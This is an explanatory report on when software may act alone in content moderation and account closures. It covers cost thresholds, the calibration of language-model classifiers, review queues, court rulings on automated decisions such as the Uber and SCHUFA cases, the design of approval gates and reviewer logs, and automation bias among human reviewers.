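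Meta had few penalties to choose from. It had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped the owner from broadcasting live. Only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, and many of them never do. Facebook accounts can be temporarily suspended for repeated violations, but Instagram accounts can't, so the next penalty was permanent closure. The Oversight Board proposed a fixed period in read-only mode, and a long but temporary suspension for grave violations with mitigating circumstances. Such penalties would help reviewers as well as users, because a reviewer unsure whether a threat was serious could suspend the account and escalate the case instead of choosing between leaving it open and closing it permanently.

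Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry instead of formal recommendations to Meta. It wants companies to publish their thresholds for each penalty, the factors their staff weigh before closing an account, and how automation contributed to the decision. Meta's explanations were hard to follow and in places contradictory. One page listed five strikes as the threshold for a 30-day restriction on creating content, and another listed ten.

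Deciding whether a picture breaks a rule is separate from deciding whether its owner should lose the account, so a company that requires human approval for closures has to specify that the reviewer makes both decisions. In February 2026, for example, Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement, and whose name contained a racial slur. The account had posted nothing else. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), a human reviewer found that the picture broke the rules, and Meta then removed it, applied a severe strike and disabled the account. Meta would have removed the picture as a content violation if it had been an ordinary post, but considered that using it as a profile picture signalled support for the movement.

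## Setting the threshold between automatic action and human review

After ranking its actions, a company still has to decide what confidence level software must reach before taking one of them without human review. The right threshold depends on the harm a wrongful action does, the cost of a review, and the harm a real violation does while it awaits review.

### The cost rule

Suppose software flags a post that has a probability p of breaking a rule. Let F be the harm done by a wrongful action, c the cost of one review, and d the harm that a real violation does while it waits for a reviewer. Assume for now that reviewers are always right.

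If software acts at once, the only cost comes from acting against an innocent user, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If the company sends the post to a reviewer, it pays c whatever the answer, and a real violation also does the harm d, so the expected cost is c + pd. Automatic action is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than c + pd, which rearranges to:

p > (F − c) / (F + d)

The cost of one review is a convenient unit, which makes c = 1. An F of 20 then means that one wrongful action does damage equal to the cost of 20 reviews.

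| Example | F | d | Threshold | Chance that a user at the threshold is innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an ordinary post | 20 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 in 20 |
| Closing an account | 2,000 | 0 | 0.9995 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Closing an account used for threats | 2,000 | 500 | About 0.80 | 1 in 5 |

In the first case, the company would have to pay for 20 reviews to prevent one wrongful removal, and that removal does no more damage than the reviews cost. Software can therefore act on any post that scores above 0.95. Fewer than one in 20 of those decisions should be mistakes, since the posts all score above the threshold.

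If a mistake is 100 times as harmful, the acceptable risk of making it is 100 times lower. Software may close an account only if the chance that the owner is innocent is below one in 2,000.

In the third case, a wrongful closure does just as much damage, but waiting now does serious harm too. At a probability of 0.80, the expected loss from acting at once is 0.2 × 2,000 = 400, and the expected loss from waiting is 0.8 × 500 = 400 plus the review. The rule therefore lets software close accounts when one owner in five is innocent. Few people would accept that, but the rule considers only closing the account at once or leaving it open until the review. If software can freeze the account during the review, d falls almost to zero and the threshold for closing it returns to nearly 0.9995.

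A company also needs a lower threshold, below which it leaves posts alone. If a violation does harm m when nobody acts on it, the expected harm from ignoring a post is pm, and a review is worthwhile when p is above c / (m − d). With m = 50 and d = 0, the lower threshold is 0.02, so in the first example people would review every post scored between 0.02 and 0.95.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they confirm a share a of the wrongful flags they see, and clear a share b of the real violations. A review then prevents only (1 − a)F of the damage from a wrongful action, and it lets through some violations that software would have stopped. The rule becomes:

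p > ((1 − a)F − c) / ((1 − a)F + d + bm)

In the account closure example, with F = 2,000 and d = 0, the threshold drops from 0.9995 to 0.995 if reviewers confirm nine in ten wrongful flags, because each review then prevents only a tenth as many wrongful closures on average. If reviewers instead catch every wrongful flag but clear one in ten violations, and a missed violation costs 500, the threshold drops to about 0.975. A reviewer who approves every flag prevents no wrongful closures, so under the rule the company would skip review to save money and let software act at any score. Innocent users would be no better off, so the sensible response is to fix the review.

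### Whether a score of 0.95 means 95%

The rule uses the probability that a case is a violation, but a classifier or language model produces a score. A system is well calibrated if its scores match the probabilities, so that 95% of the cases scored 0.95 are violations. If only 80% are, a company with a threshold of 0.95 accepts four times as many mistakes at the threshold as it intended.

Researchers measure calibration by grouping judgments by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) did this for language models on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. All six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13 percentage points for OLMo-2-7B and 37 for Llama-3.1-8B.

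The averages don't show where the errors fall. Llama's confidence was off by only 3 points on harmful items but by 73 on harmless ones, and it flagged 85% of the harmless items. It was therefore least reliable on the items where errors lead to wrongful actions. OLMo had the smallest gap of the five models that Hu ranked, yet it missed 54% of the harmful items. These are small models from 2024, and larger or newer ones may do better, but a company can't assume so without testing them.

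Part of the problem is easy to fix. Hu used a technique called temperature scaling, which stretches or shrinks all of a model's scores by a single number. Fitting that number for each model on half the items cut the calibration gap on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The order of the scores didn't change, so a model that gave higher scores to its wrong flags than to its right ones would still do so.

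Guard models, which developers train specifically for moderation, were better calibrated and raised fewer false alarms, though several missed more violations outside their documented categories. An earlier audit of nine guard models, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), had found overconfidence in them too.

Scores that are well calibrated on a test set may also be poorly calibrated on a live platform. Suppose half the posts in a test set are violations, and 95% of the posts that score 0.95 are violations. A violation is then 19 times as likely as an innocent post to get that score. If innocent posts outnumber violations by 999 to 1, as in the example in the first section, fewer than 2% of the posts with the same score will be violations. A company has to calibrate its scores on its own traffic and recalibrate them when that traffic changes.

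Setting a threshold is harder with language models because there are two ways to get a confidence score from them. One is to read the probability that the model assigned to its answer. The other is to ask the model how confident it is, but its reply is also generated text and may not match how often it is right. In Hu's main comparison, stated confidence was better calibrated than the assigned probability for every model. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how the stated scores of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, typically cluster at a few high values whether or not the answer is right.

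Companies that rent a model may have to rely on its stated confidence. For example, OpenAI's interface doesn't provide answer probabilities for gpt-5.4-mini, so Hu could record only the model's stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that calibration improved four- to sevenfold when stated confidence was adjusted to match the model's internal estimate of its accuracy. Reading that estimate requires access to the model's internals, which customers usually don't have.

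### When a high threshold becomes a ban

A threshold of 0.9995 is very hard to apply. Hu used a scale of 1 to 10 for stated confidence, with nothing between 9 and 10, so software would have to act on every case scored 10 or on none. A model that gives mostly high scores would give a 10 to many cases it had wrong. Answer probabilities come in finer steps, but telling 0.9995 from 0.995 takes thousands of checked cases.

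If a company believes that avoiding one wrongful closure is worth 2,000 reviews, it should therefore treat the required score as unattainable and forbid software to close accounts on its own. A flat ban is also easier to enforce. An auditor can check the case log for a named reviewer's approval, but would struggle to establish that a score of 0.9995 meant a 99.95% chance that the closure was right. And if an engineer lowers the threshold to 0.99 during a busy week, the accepted risk becomes 20 times as large, and few people will notice the change.

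This reasoning applies to judgments about what someone said or meant, but not to factual checks such as Anthropic's location bans, where the company can measure how often its data is wrong.

### Predicting which judgments are wrong

For actions that software may sometimes take alone, a company can do better than relying on one score. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), Bachar, Levi and colleagues trained a second, much simpler model to predict whether a language model's moderation judgment was correct. Most of the team works at Zefr, which checks online content for advertisers.

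A language model first classifies whether a piece of content belongs in a category such as hate or violence, answering yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". A second model then estimates the chance that this classification is right, using three signals: how the probability was spread over the possible answers, the language model's reported confidence, and whether its answer was inconclusive. If the estimate is too low, the system sends the case to a person. A senior reviewer can handle cases with missing evidence, while cases with an unclear definition need the people who write the policy.

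Bachar and colleagues also tried signals from step-by-step reasoning but left them out of the results, because asking for reasoning made the models more confident without making that confidence more accurate.

The researchers tested the method on 1,680 English texts published by OpenAI and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. They used nine language models, seven of which had results on both sets. They compared the method with thresholds set on three simpler measures: the probability of the top answer, its lead over the second, and entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. On the texts, the method did better than all three for every model. With gpt-4o-mini, the chance that a randomly chosen correct judgment scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 84% to 93%. The system sent 148 of about 900 test cases to reviewers, compared with 331 for the cheapest of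 the simpler methods, and the reported cost fell from $132 to $38.

The $38 figure is too low because the cost formula adds a charge for every error that gets through and also subtracts a credit for every error a reviewer catches, which counts the same benefit twice. Counting each cost once gives about $123 for the new method and $219 for the best simple one. The new method is still cheaper than the simple one, but trusting gpt-4o-mini on everything would have cost $127, so selective review saved only about $4. About 50 of the model's 150 errors still got through.

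The saving was small because the estimated cost of an error was low. Bachar and colleagues based it on the customers a business would lose, and one error came to only about 1.6 times the cost of a review. At that ratio, a review is worth its cost only if the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. A well-calibrated system choosing between yes and no would never be that likely to be wrong, since it could give the other answer. The method might save much more where an error costs as much as 20 reviews, but the experiment doesn't test that.

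Results on the videos were mixed. The reported cost for gpt-4o fell from $40 to $29, but for Qwen3-32B and gemini-2.0-flash-lite, the method cost more than trusting the model on everything, even under the generous formula. The method also needs cases with known answers to learn from. It assigns the same penalty to every error, which Bachar and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A company could instead set a separate penalty for each type of action, as the cost rule does.

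### A guaranteed rate of agreement

None of these methods guarantees a particular error rate. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method that does. The user chooses how often the model should agree with people, say 85% of the time, and collects a few hundred cases that people have already judged. The method starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it in steps. At each one, it calculates how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be, given the sample size, and it stops before that figure exceeds 15%. In the experiments, the guarantee was set to hold with 90% probability.

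Jung and colleagues studied when to trust an AI model to pick the better of two chatbot answers or summaries. In one test, they aimed for 85% agreement and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different samples. When they took GPT-4's confidence at face value and trusted anything above 0.85, they reached the target in 0.1% of the runs. Their own method reached it in 91% of the runs by judging fewer cases, 63% instead of 95%.

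Part of the gain came from a better measure of confidence. The system runs the same question through a model several times, each time with examples of how a different person had judged similar cases, and uses the level of agreement among the answers as its measure of confidence. It starts with cheap models and moves to more expensive ones when confidence is low. If confidence is still low with the last model, the system gives no answer, and in moderation the case would go to a person. Human judges disagreed more often about the cases the system left unanswered, which suggests that it was identifying the difficult ones.

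A platform would need to adapt the guarantee before using it. The guarantee covers agreement with most human judges, who may share a blind spot. It also applies to all the accepted cases together, so the error rate could be far higher in one language than another. Nearly all posts are innocent, so agreement across all posts would be as misleading as overall accuracy. The platform would therefore have to apply the method only to cases where software proposes to act.

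The guarantee assumes that later cases resemble the sample. It held when Jung and colleagues calibrated it on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on another, but people who want to evade moderation change their behaviour on purpose. Sample size also limits how strong the guarantee can be. A sample of 500 cases with no errors would support a guarantee of about 99.5%, well short of 99.95%.

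### Knowing when a person would do better

When a model is unsure, human review may not help, because the reviewer may be no more accurate. Suppose a model correctly judges 70% of sarcastic posts in a regional dialect and 70% of badly blurred photographs, while reviewers correctly judge about 95% of the posts and 70% of the photographs. A confidence threshold treats the two groups the same, even though 100 reviews of each would prevent about 25 errors among the posts and none among the photographs.

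Learning to defer is a method of training a system both to classify cases and to decide which ones to hand over to a person. It uses past cases that record both the human decision and the correct answer. Training penalises the system's errors on the cases it keeps, people's errors on the cases it hands over, and usually each handover. The system therefore learns to hand over a case when a person is likely to do better by enough to outweigh any penalty for the handover. Some versions also choose among reviewers with different skills.

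Moderation rarely has correct answers that are independent of the reviewers. If a system that assigns cases to reviewers treats another reviewer's decision as the correct answer, it will learn to send cases to people who agree with each other. It also has to relearn where to send cases when the policy changes or experienced staff leave.

### When the queue grows

Most versions of learning to defer assign a fixed penalty to each handover, as if a reviewer were always available. In practice, each case a company sends to review makes the others wait longer. Suppose reviewers can handle 10,000 cases a day, and a fixed threshold normally sends them 9,000. If volume doubles during an election while staffing stays the same, 18,000 cases arrive each day and the backlog grows by 8,000 a day. The table assumes F = 20, c = 1, and a real violation does harm of 5 for each day it waits.

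| Days into the surge | Cases waiting | Wait for a new case | d | Threshold under the cost rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Few | Short | About 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 8,000 | 0.8 days | 4 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 24,000 | 2.4 days | 12 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 40,000 | 4 days | 20 | 0.48 |

If the company keeps its threshold at 0.95, a violating post that arrives after five days will do as much harm while it waits for review as a wrongful removal would. If the company instead sets the threshold by comparing those two harms, software will soon be removing posts that are as likely to be innocent as not. The extra removals would shorten the queue and let the company raise the threshold somewhat, but innocent users would still lose posts because the company is short of staff.

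Review queues can grow long even without a surge in cases. In the simplest textbook model, with one reviewer and cases arriving at random, an average of about 8 cases are waiting when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and about 98 when the reviewer is busy 99% of the time. A threshold that keeps every reviewer fully occupied leaves no spare capacity for normal variation in workload.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposed changing which cases go to review as the queue changes. In its model, software immediately decides whether to keep or remove each post, and a reviewer may later reverse the decision. The software estimates the expected harm of its own best guess over the time people are likely to view the post, which a review could avoid. It sends the post to review only if that harm, suitably weighted, outweighs the number of similar posts already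 waiting. Reviewers therefore see cases with minor doubts when the queue is short, but only those where a mistake would do the most harm when it is long.

Cases further from the threshold are sometimes more worth reviewing than those closest to it. One kind of post may be harmless on average but include a few very harmful examples, while posts of another kind are all slightly objectionable. Reviewing the first kind is more useful, even though the second kind's average score is closer to the threshold.

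In one simulation, Lykouris and Weng cut the number of reviewers from nine to two for a fifth of the time. Their method stayed close to the best achievable result throughout. Rules that ignored the number of cases waiting for review did much worse, including one that adjusted to the volume of posts and the number of reviewers.

In a second simulation, the software learned only from posts that people reviewed. One kind of post never got to the front of the queue, so the software never learned that 95% of those posts were harmful. Lykouris and Weng solved this by occasionally giving priority to a post from a group the software had little data on, which took some reviewer time but corrected the error.

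The model assumes that reviewers are always right and allows software to act before they do, so it doesn't suit actions that require prior review. A company can adjust the threshold for ordinary removals as the review queue grows or shrinks, but it should reserve enough reviewer time for account closures and other actions inside the oversight boundary. Otherwise, a group that flooded the service with false reports could use up the reviewer time an unrelated user needs to get a human decision.

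### Putting a price on a lost account

All of these calculations need a value for F, but it's reasonable to object that some losses, such as a removed political post or a lost livelihood, don't have one. Even if they did, the calculation would weigh a user's loss against a company's savings, and the user never agreed to that exchange.

The usual reply is that any threshold implies a price for a wrongful action, whether or not anyone has calculated it. If waiting for review does no harm, the cost rule gives that price as F = c / (1 − p), where c is the cost of a review and p is the threshold. The price equals the cost of 20 reviews at a threshold of 0.95 and 100 reviews at 0.99. If a review costs €1, a company that lets software close accounts at 0.99 is treating a wrongly closed account as a €100 loss. The owner of a shop that sells only through that account could show that €100 is far too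 low, but she would find it much harder to dispute a threshold that nobody had explained.

Stating the cost assigned to an error also shows whose losses it includes. The figure that Bachar and colleagues used counts the business a company would lose through an error, so wrongly banning someone who has no other service to use may cost the company very little, however much the person loses. Often no one chooses this cost deliberately. A company that picks whatever threshold keeps the review queue manageable is implicitly basing the cost on its staffing budget. Using a single threshold also means giving a full-time creator's account the same value as a hobbyist's.

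The reply shows that companies already make this trade-off, but it doesn't show that they should be allowed to. A legislature can refuse it, as the EU did when it required a human decision before a platform suspends a delivery rider, however high the software's confidence score. Refusing also has a drawback, because reviewers spend time on near-certain cases that they could have spent on doubtful ones.

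For ordinary removals, a rough estimate of F is useful because moving F from 20 to 40 raises the threshold from 0.95 to 0.975, and a company can check whether its software meets either threshold. The exact value matters much less for permanent account closures. Whether losing an account is as bad as 2,000 reviews or 20,000, the required probability is probably higher than a company can prove its software reaches, so a person should decide.

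## What a named reviewer must be able to do

A named reviewer is a person who has authority over the decision, answers for it, and is identified in the case log. The reviewer must be free to refuse the action, since requiring a person to approve account closures achieves little if that person can only approve them. They need to see the evidence, including the surrounding conversation and the user's account of events, and they need training in the policy and the software's common mistakes. They also need enough time, and they must not be penalized for disagreeing with the software.

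A company can calculate whether its reviewers have enough time to read the evidence. Suppose software proposes to close an account over 40 messages of about 50 words each. At 250 words a minute, reading them takes eight minutes. A reviewer who has to finish 60 cases an hour has one minute for each, so she can't read all the messages before approving the closure.

Penalties for disagreeing with the software are often indirect. A company might grade reviewers by how often their decisions match the final outcome. If the final outcome is nearly always what the software recommended, a reviewer who disagrees lowers her grade even when she is right. It would be fairer to have a specialist decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the software's recommendation or the reviewer's decision, and to grade reviewers against the specialist's decisions.

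Lawmakers and courts have dealt with authority, evidence and training in some detail, but have said much less about time and penalties.

### When a score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, gave it negative information about her. When she asked for the data it held on her, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

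The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that argument in December 2023. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If a bank "draws strongly" on the score, calculating it is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Otherwise, SCHUFA would owe applicants no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

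The same could happen in moderation if a safety vendor sold a platform a risk score for each user and the platform's staff closed nearly every account with a high score. By the CJEU's reasoning, the vendor may have made an automated decision even though an employee of the platform closed the account. When a platform calculates the score itself, there is no outside vendor that could escape responsibility, so the dispute is over whether the platform's reviewers really decide anything.

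The Court didn't say how often people must follow a score before they are drawing on it strongly. The override rate, the share of machine recommendations that reviewers reject, isn't enough to decide this, because reviewers who accept 99% of recommendations may be approving them without looking, or the software may be right 99% of the time.

### Uber's two reviewers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber argued in its defence that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, then two members of a risk team made the final decision. Under Uber's protocols, they had to consider facts beyond the software's findings. The two also had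 to agree, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of an earlier stage of the dispute.

Uber's process nominally included prior review by two people. The court still found that Uber had deactivated three of the drivers by automated means alone. Uber hadn't explained how its staff influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked those drivers for their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber failed to show that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before deactivating him, and the court accepted that a person had probably been involved in his case.

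The court found that Uber hadn't shown what the risk team did with the files, not that the team had ignored them. A company with conscientious reviewers and poor records could therefore lose in the same way. The court didn't require reviewers to interview the driver, but doing so is good evidence of a review and also useful, because he may know that a road closure caused the suspicious detour.

Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that under EU regulators' guidelines, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, which means a driver can lose that right when a person makes the final decision, even if an algorithm played a crucial part. In the Ola case, the court helped the drivers by treating a "fraud probability score"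 as an automated decision, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment.

Uber's later dispute with the Dutch privacy regulator, which fined it €824,990,000 in August 2026, concerned decisions made without any reviewer. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber deactivated drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low ratings. Uber said it would appeal and denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

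### Definitions in the UK and California

In the UK, Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Article 22B restricts the use of sensitive data, Article 22C sets out the safeguards, and Article 22D lets ministers add detail through regulations.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains what makes human involvement meaningful. The reviewer should assess the decision while the outcome can still change, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and consider the data behind the decision. The review must take place in every case, before the company applies the decision. Spot checks don't qualify because they leave some decisions unchecked. Designing the software doesn't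 qualify either. The ICO also tells companies to record how the reviewer was involved.

This guidance is a draft, and the consultation on it was due to close on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. Companies that don't meet its criteria aren't necessarily breaking the law, since the UK now lets software make most significant decisions if the safeguards are in place, but they do need to know whether their decisions are solely automated. After speaking to 30 employers, the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated recruitment decisions, and Chambers reports that employers often didn't realise it. A moderation team could easily make the same mistake.

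Under California's privacy regulations, as summarised by Kegler Brown, a decision counts as having human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the software's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision. According to the National Law Review, this will probably push the work towards fairly senior staff, which would be expensive for a platform that pays outside contractors to review posts.

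*FSOR Appendix B*, from California's privacy agency (CPPA), confirms that the state's duties apply only when a business uses the technology for a "significant decision", such as one about work, housing, education, lending or health care. The rules probably cover a driver's work account, but they don't cover an ordinary social media account.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The first four paragraphs of Article 14 deal with the design of high-risk AI systems. Paragraph 1 requires developers to build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The developer can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the organisation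 that uses it.

Under paragraph 4, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. They also need the power to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system.

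The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that decide whether to end someone's work relationship, but not ordinary content moderation. Article 14 will therefore matter for drivers and riders once it applies.

| Rule | What the reviewer needs | Ordinary user accounts | Drivers' and riders' accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision | Applies if the effect is significant | Applies |
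| UK Articles 22A to 22D, with the ICO's draft criteria | Authority, training, the relevant data, and review before the decision takes effect | Apply if the effect is significant | Apply |
| California's regulations | Understanding of the output, other relevant information, authority | A model only | Probably apply |
| AI Act Article 14(1) to (4) | Knowledge of the system's limits, awareness of automation bias, power to override and stop it | A model only | Will apply to many systems |

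None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review. The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closest to protecting reviewers from penalties. It protects staff who oversee and evaluate a platform's automated systems from being dismissed or disciplined for doing that job, but its wording doesn't clearly cover someone who decides a single suspension.

### How an approval gate works

A written rule that people must approve closures is weak if the AI system has the technical ability to close accounts itself. An approval gate is software that withholds this ability until a reviewer has decided. It can work as follows:

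1. The AI system files a proposed action with the rule it relies on, the posts or messages at issue, their context and its confidence score. It can add cases to the review queue, but has no permission to act on accounts.
2. The gate checks the action against the oversight boundary. If the action needs prior review, the gate blocks it and assigns the case to a reviewer with suitable training.
3. The reviewer signs in with their own credentials, since a shared login would make it impossible to tell who decided. They see the evidence, the account's history and anything the user has said.
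4. The reviewer approves the action, changes it or rejects it, and writes down why. They can also ask for more evidence or escalate the case.
5. After an approval, the gate issues a permission that works once, for that action on that account. If the AI system later proposes a heavier penalty, it has to file a new case.
6. The gate adds the decision to a log that neither the reviewer nor the AI system can edit.

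An entry in the log might look like this invented example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Permanent closure for a credible threat, confidence 0.97 |
| Model version | Threat classifier 4.2 |
| Policy version | Violence policy of 3 September 2026 |
| Evidence opened | Three posts, the full thread, the user's statement |
| Reviewer | Staff number 2207 |
| Time | Opened 14:02, decided 14:13 |
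| Decision | Changed to removal of one post |
| Reasons | Two posts quote song lyrics. The third insults the target but doesn't threaten him. |

A later auditor needs the policy version to judge the reviewer by the rules in force when the decision was made. If a company discovers a fault in its classifier, it can use the model version to find and review again every case the fault may have affected. Uber could have used records like these to show the Amsterdam court how often its staff had spoken to drivers or rejected the software's findings.

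A log can show that some reviews were too quick, such as an approval after 12 seconds or one where the reviewer never opened the evidence, but it can't prove that anyone thought about the case. The log will also contain private messages and accusations, so the company should limit who can read it and how long it keeps each entry.

### When no reviewer is available

If nobody reviews a proposed account closure in time, the gate should keep blocking it. If silence counted as approval, the software would close more accounts without review whenever the company was short of reviewers.

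If someone's life is at risk, software can freeze the account while the gate alerts an on-call reviewer. If no one responds before the freeze expires, lifting it may put a victim back in danger, while renewing it automatically may shut an innocent user out for weeks. A reasonable rule is that only a person can renew the freeze, with written reasons, and that the company keeps someone on call for any category where lifting it could be dangerous. Covering all 168 hours in a week takes at least five people working 40 hours each.

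Temporary measures can also break the law. Uber told Reuters that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, but the Dutch regulator still treated them as automated decisions with significant effects. The Platform Work Directive will rule out automatic suspensions of riders, however short. Withholding the disputed fare might be enough when the suspicion is about money, but when it is about passengers' safety, the platform needs a reviewer on duty.

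### Whether to tell the user who decided

The reviewer's name has to be in the internal record, or nobody can check their training, spot a conflict of interest or ask them to explain the decision. Recording the name doesn't require giving it to the user, which is usually a bad choice.

People who ban violent users can become targets. In 2017, the Guardian reported that a software fault had exposed the personal profiles of Facebook moderators to administrators of groups whose members they had banned. The fault affected more than 1,000 staff. One moderator left Ireland and went into hiding after people linked to a suspected terrorist group viewed his profile. Named reviewers are also easier to bribe or threaten, and they may hesitate to approve a justified ban if they expect a dangerous user to learn their name.

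In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU Court of Justice held that people have no general right to know which employees looked at their data on the employer's instructions. The exception is when someone needs the name to exercise their rights, and even then the employee's rights must be considered.

A user still has good reasons to want some information about who made the decision. The company can say whether it was a person, describe that person's role, and give a case number that lets a court or regulator identify them. It can also guarantee that someone else will handle the appeal. The Platform Work Directive gives workers access to a contact person who can discuss the reasons for a decision but doesn't have to be the one who made it.

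### Who takes the blame

Keeping a reviewer's name from the public doesn't protect them from blame inside the company. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it even though the operator had little control.

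One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the confused pilots stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes, but Elish pointed to the automation, which had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

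A moderator doesn't choose the model, write the policy or set her hourly target, but hers may be the only name on the closed case. If the decision causes a scandal, the company can say that a trained employee approved it. On this view, naming a reviewer gives the company someone to blame without making users safer.

The objection that a named reviewer takes the blame for decisions she doesn't control is weaker if she can refuse to sign, because she then has some control. Removing her name would also make it easier for everyone in the department to disown the decision. A better answer is to have the log also name the managers who approved the model, the threshold and the reviewer's workload that day, so that investigators can examine their choices as well.

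Reviewers also need a safe way to say that they can't decide. "Not enough evidence" and "not enough time" should be valid answers that send the case to someone else without counting against the reviewer. If a reviewer reads the evidence, applies the policy and still makes a mistake, the company should correct the decision and look for the cause without disciplining her. If she approves 300 closures without opening the evidence, the company should ask harder questions, both of her and of the manager who set a target of 60 cases an hour, which left her no time to read it.

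## Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

A reviewer who has the authority, evidence and time to reject a wrongful closure may still approve it. She may trust the software too readily, lose concentration, or see so few wrongful flags that she stops expecting them. Few researchers have run controlled experiments on working moderators, so most of the evidence comes from studies of recruiters, radiologists, airport screeners and laboratory volunteers.

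### Trusting the recommendation

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error means following the software's wrong advice despite evidence against it, such as approving a ban when the thread shows that the user was quoting someone else's threat. An omission error means failing to act because the software raised no alarm, such as overlooking a threat because the classifier marked only the insult next to it.

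Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, according to research that Ben Green reviews in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). In one study he cites, London police assigned to check a facial recognition system's matches judged them correct three times as often as they actually were.

People who work with language models can make the same mistake. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted misinformation in a model's responses and measured how much it influenced participants' final answers. Participants who relied on the model least tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after checking the response, while those who relied on it most kept returning to the response. A moderation tool could record similar behaviour,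 such as whether a reviewer reads the thread before the model's explanation. But requiring everyone to read the thread first might not help, because the experiment found only a correlation between these habits and lower reliance.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose which applicant in each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had recommendations from a "generic" model that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the last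 group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. But even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this tendency to reject a machine's advice algorithm aversion. The reviewers rejected nearly half the recommendations and still passed on the model's bias, so frequent disagreement doesn't prove that oversight works.

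Hiring leaves more room for personal preference than applying a written policy, so the effect could be smaller in moderation. But the study's participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, which moderators need too. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

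Recent experience may make people more careful. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after a scandal over public authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm. They found no selective adherence, the tendency to follow an algorithm mainly when it confirms what one already believes. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination, but a company can't count on a recent scandal to keep its reviewers alert.

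### Why people miss rare errors

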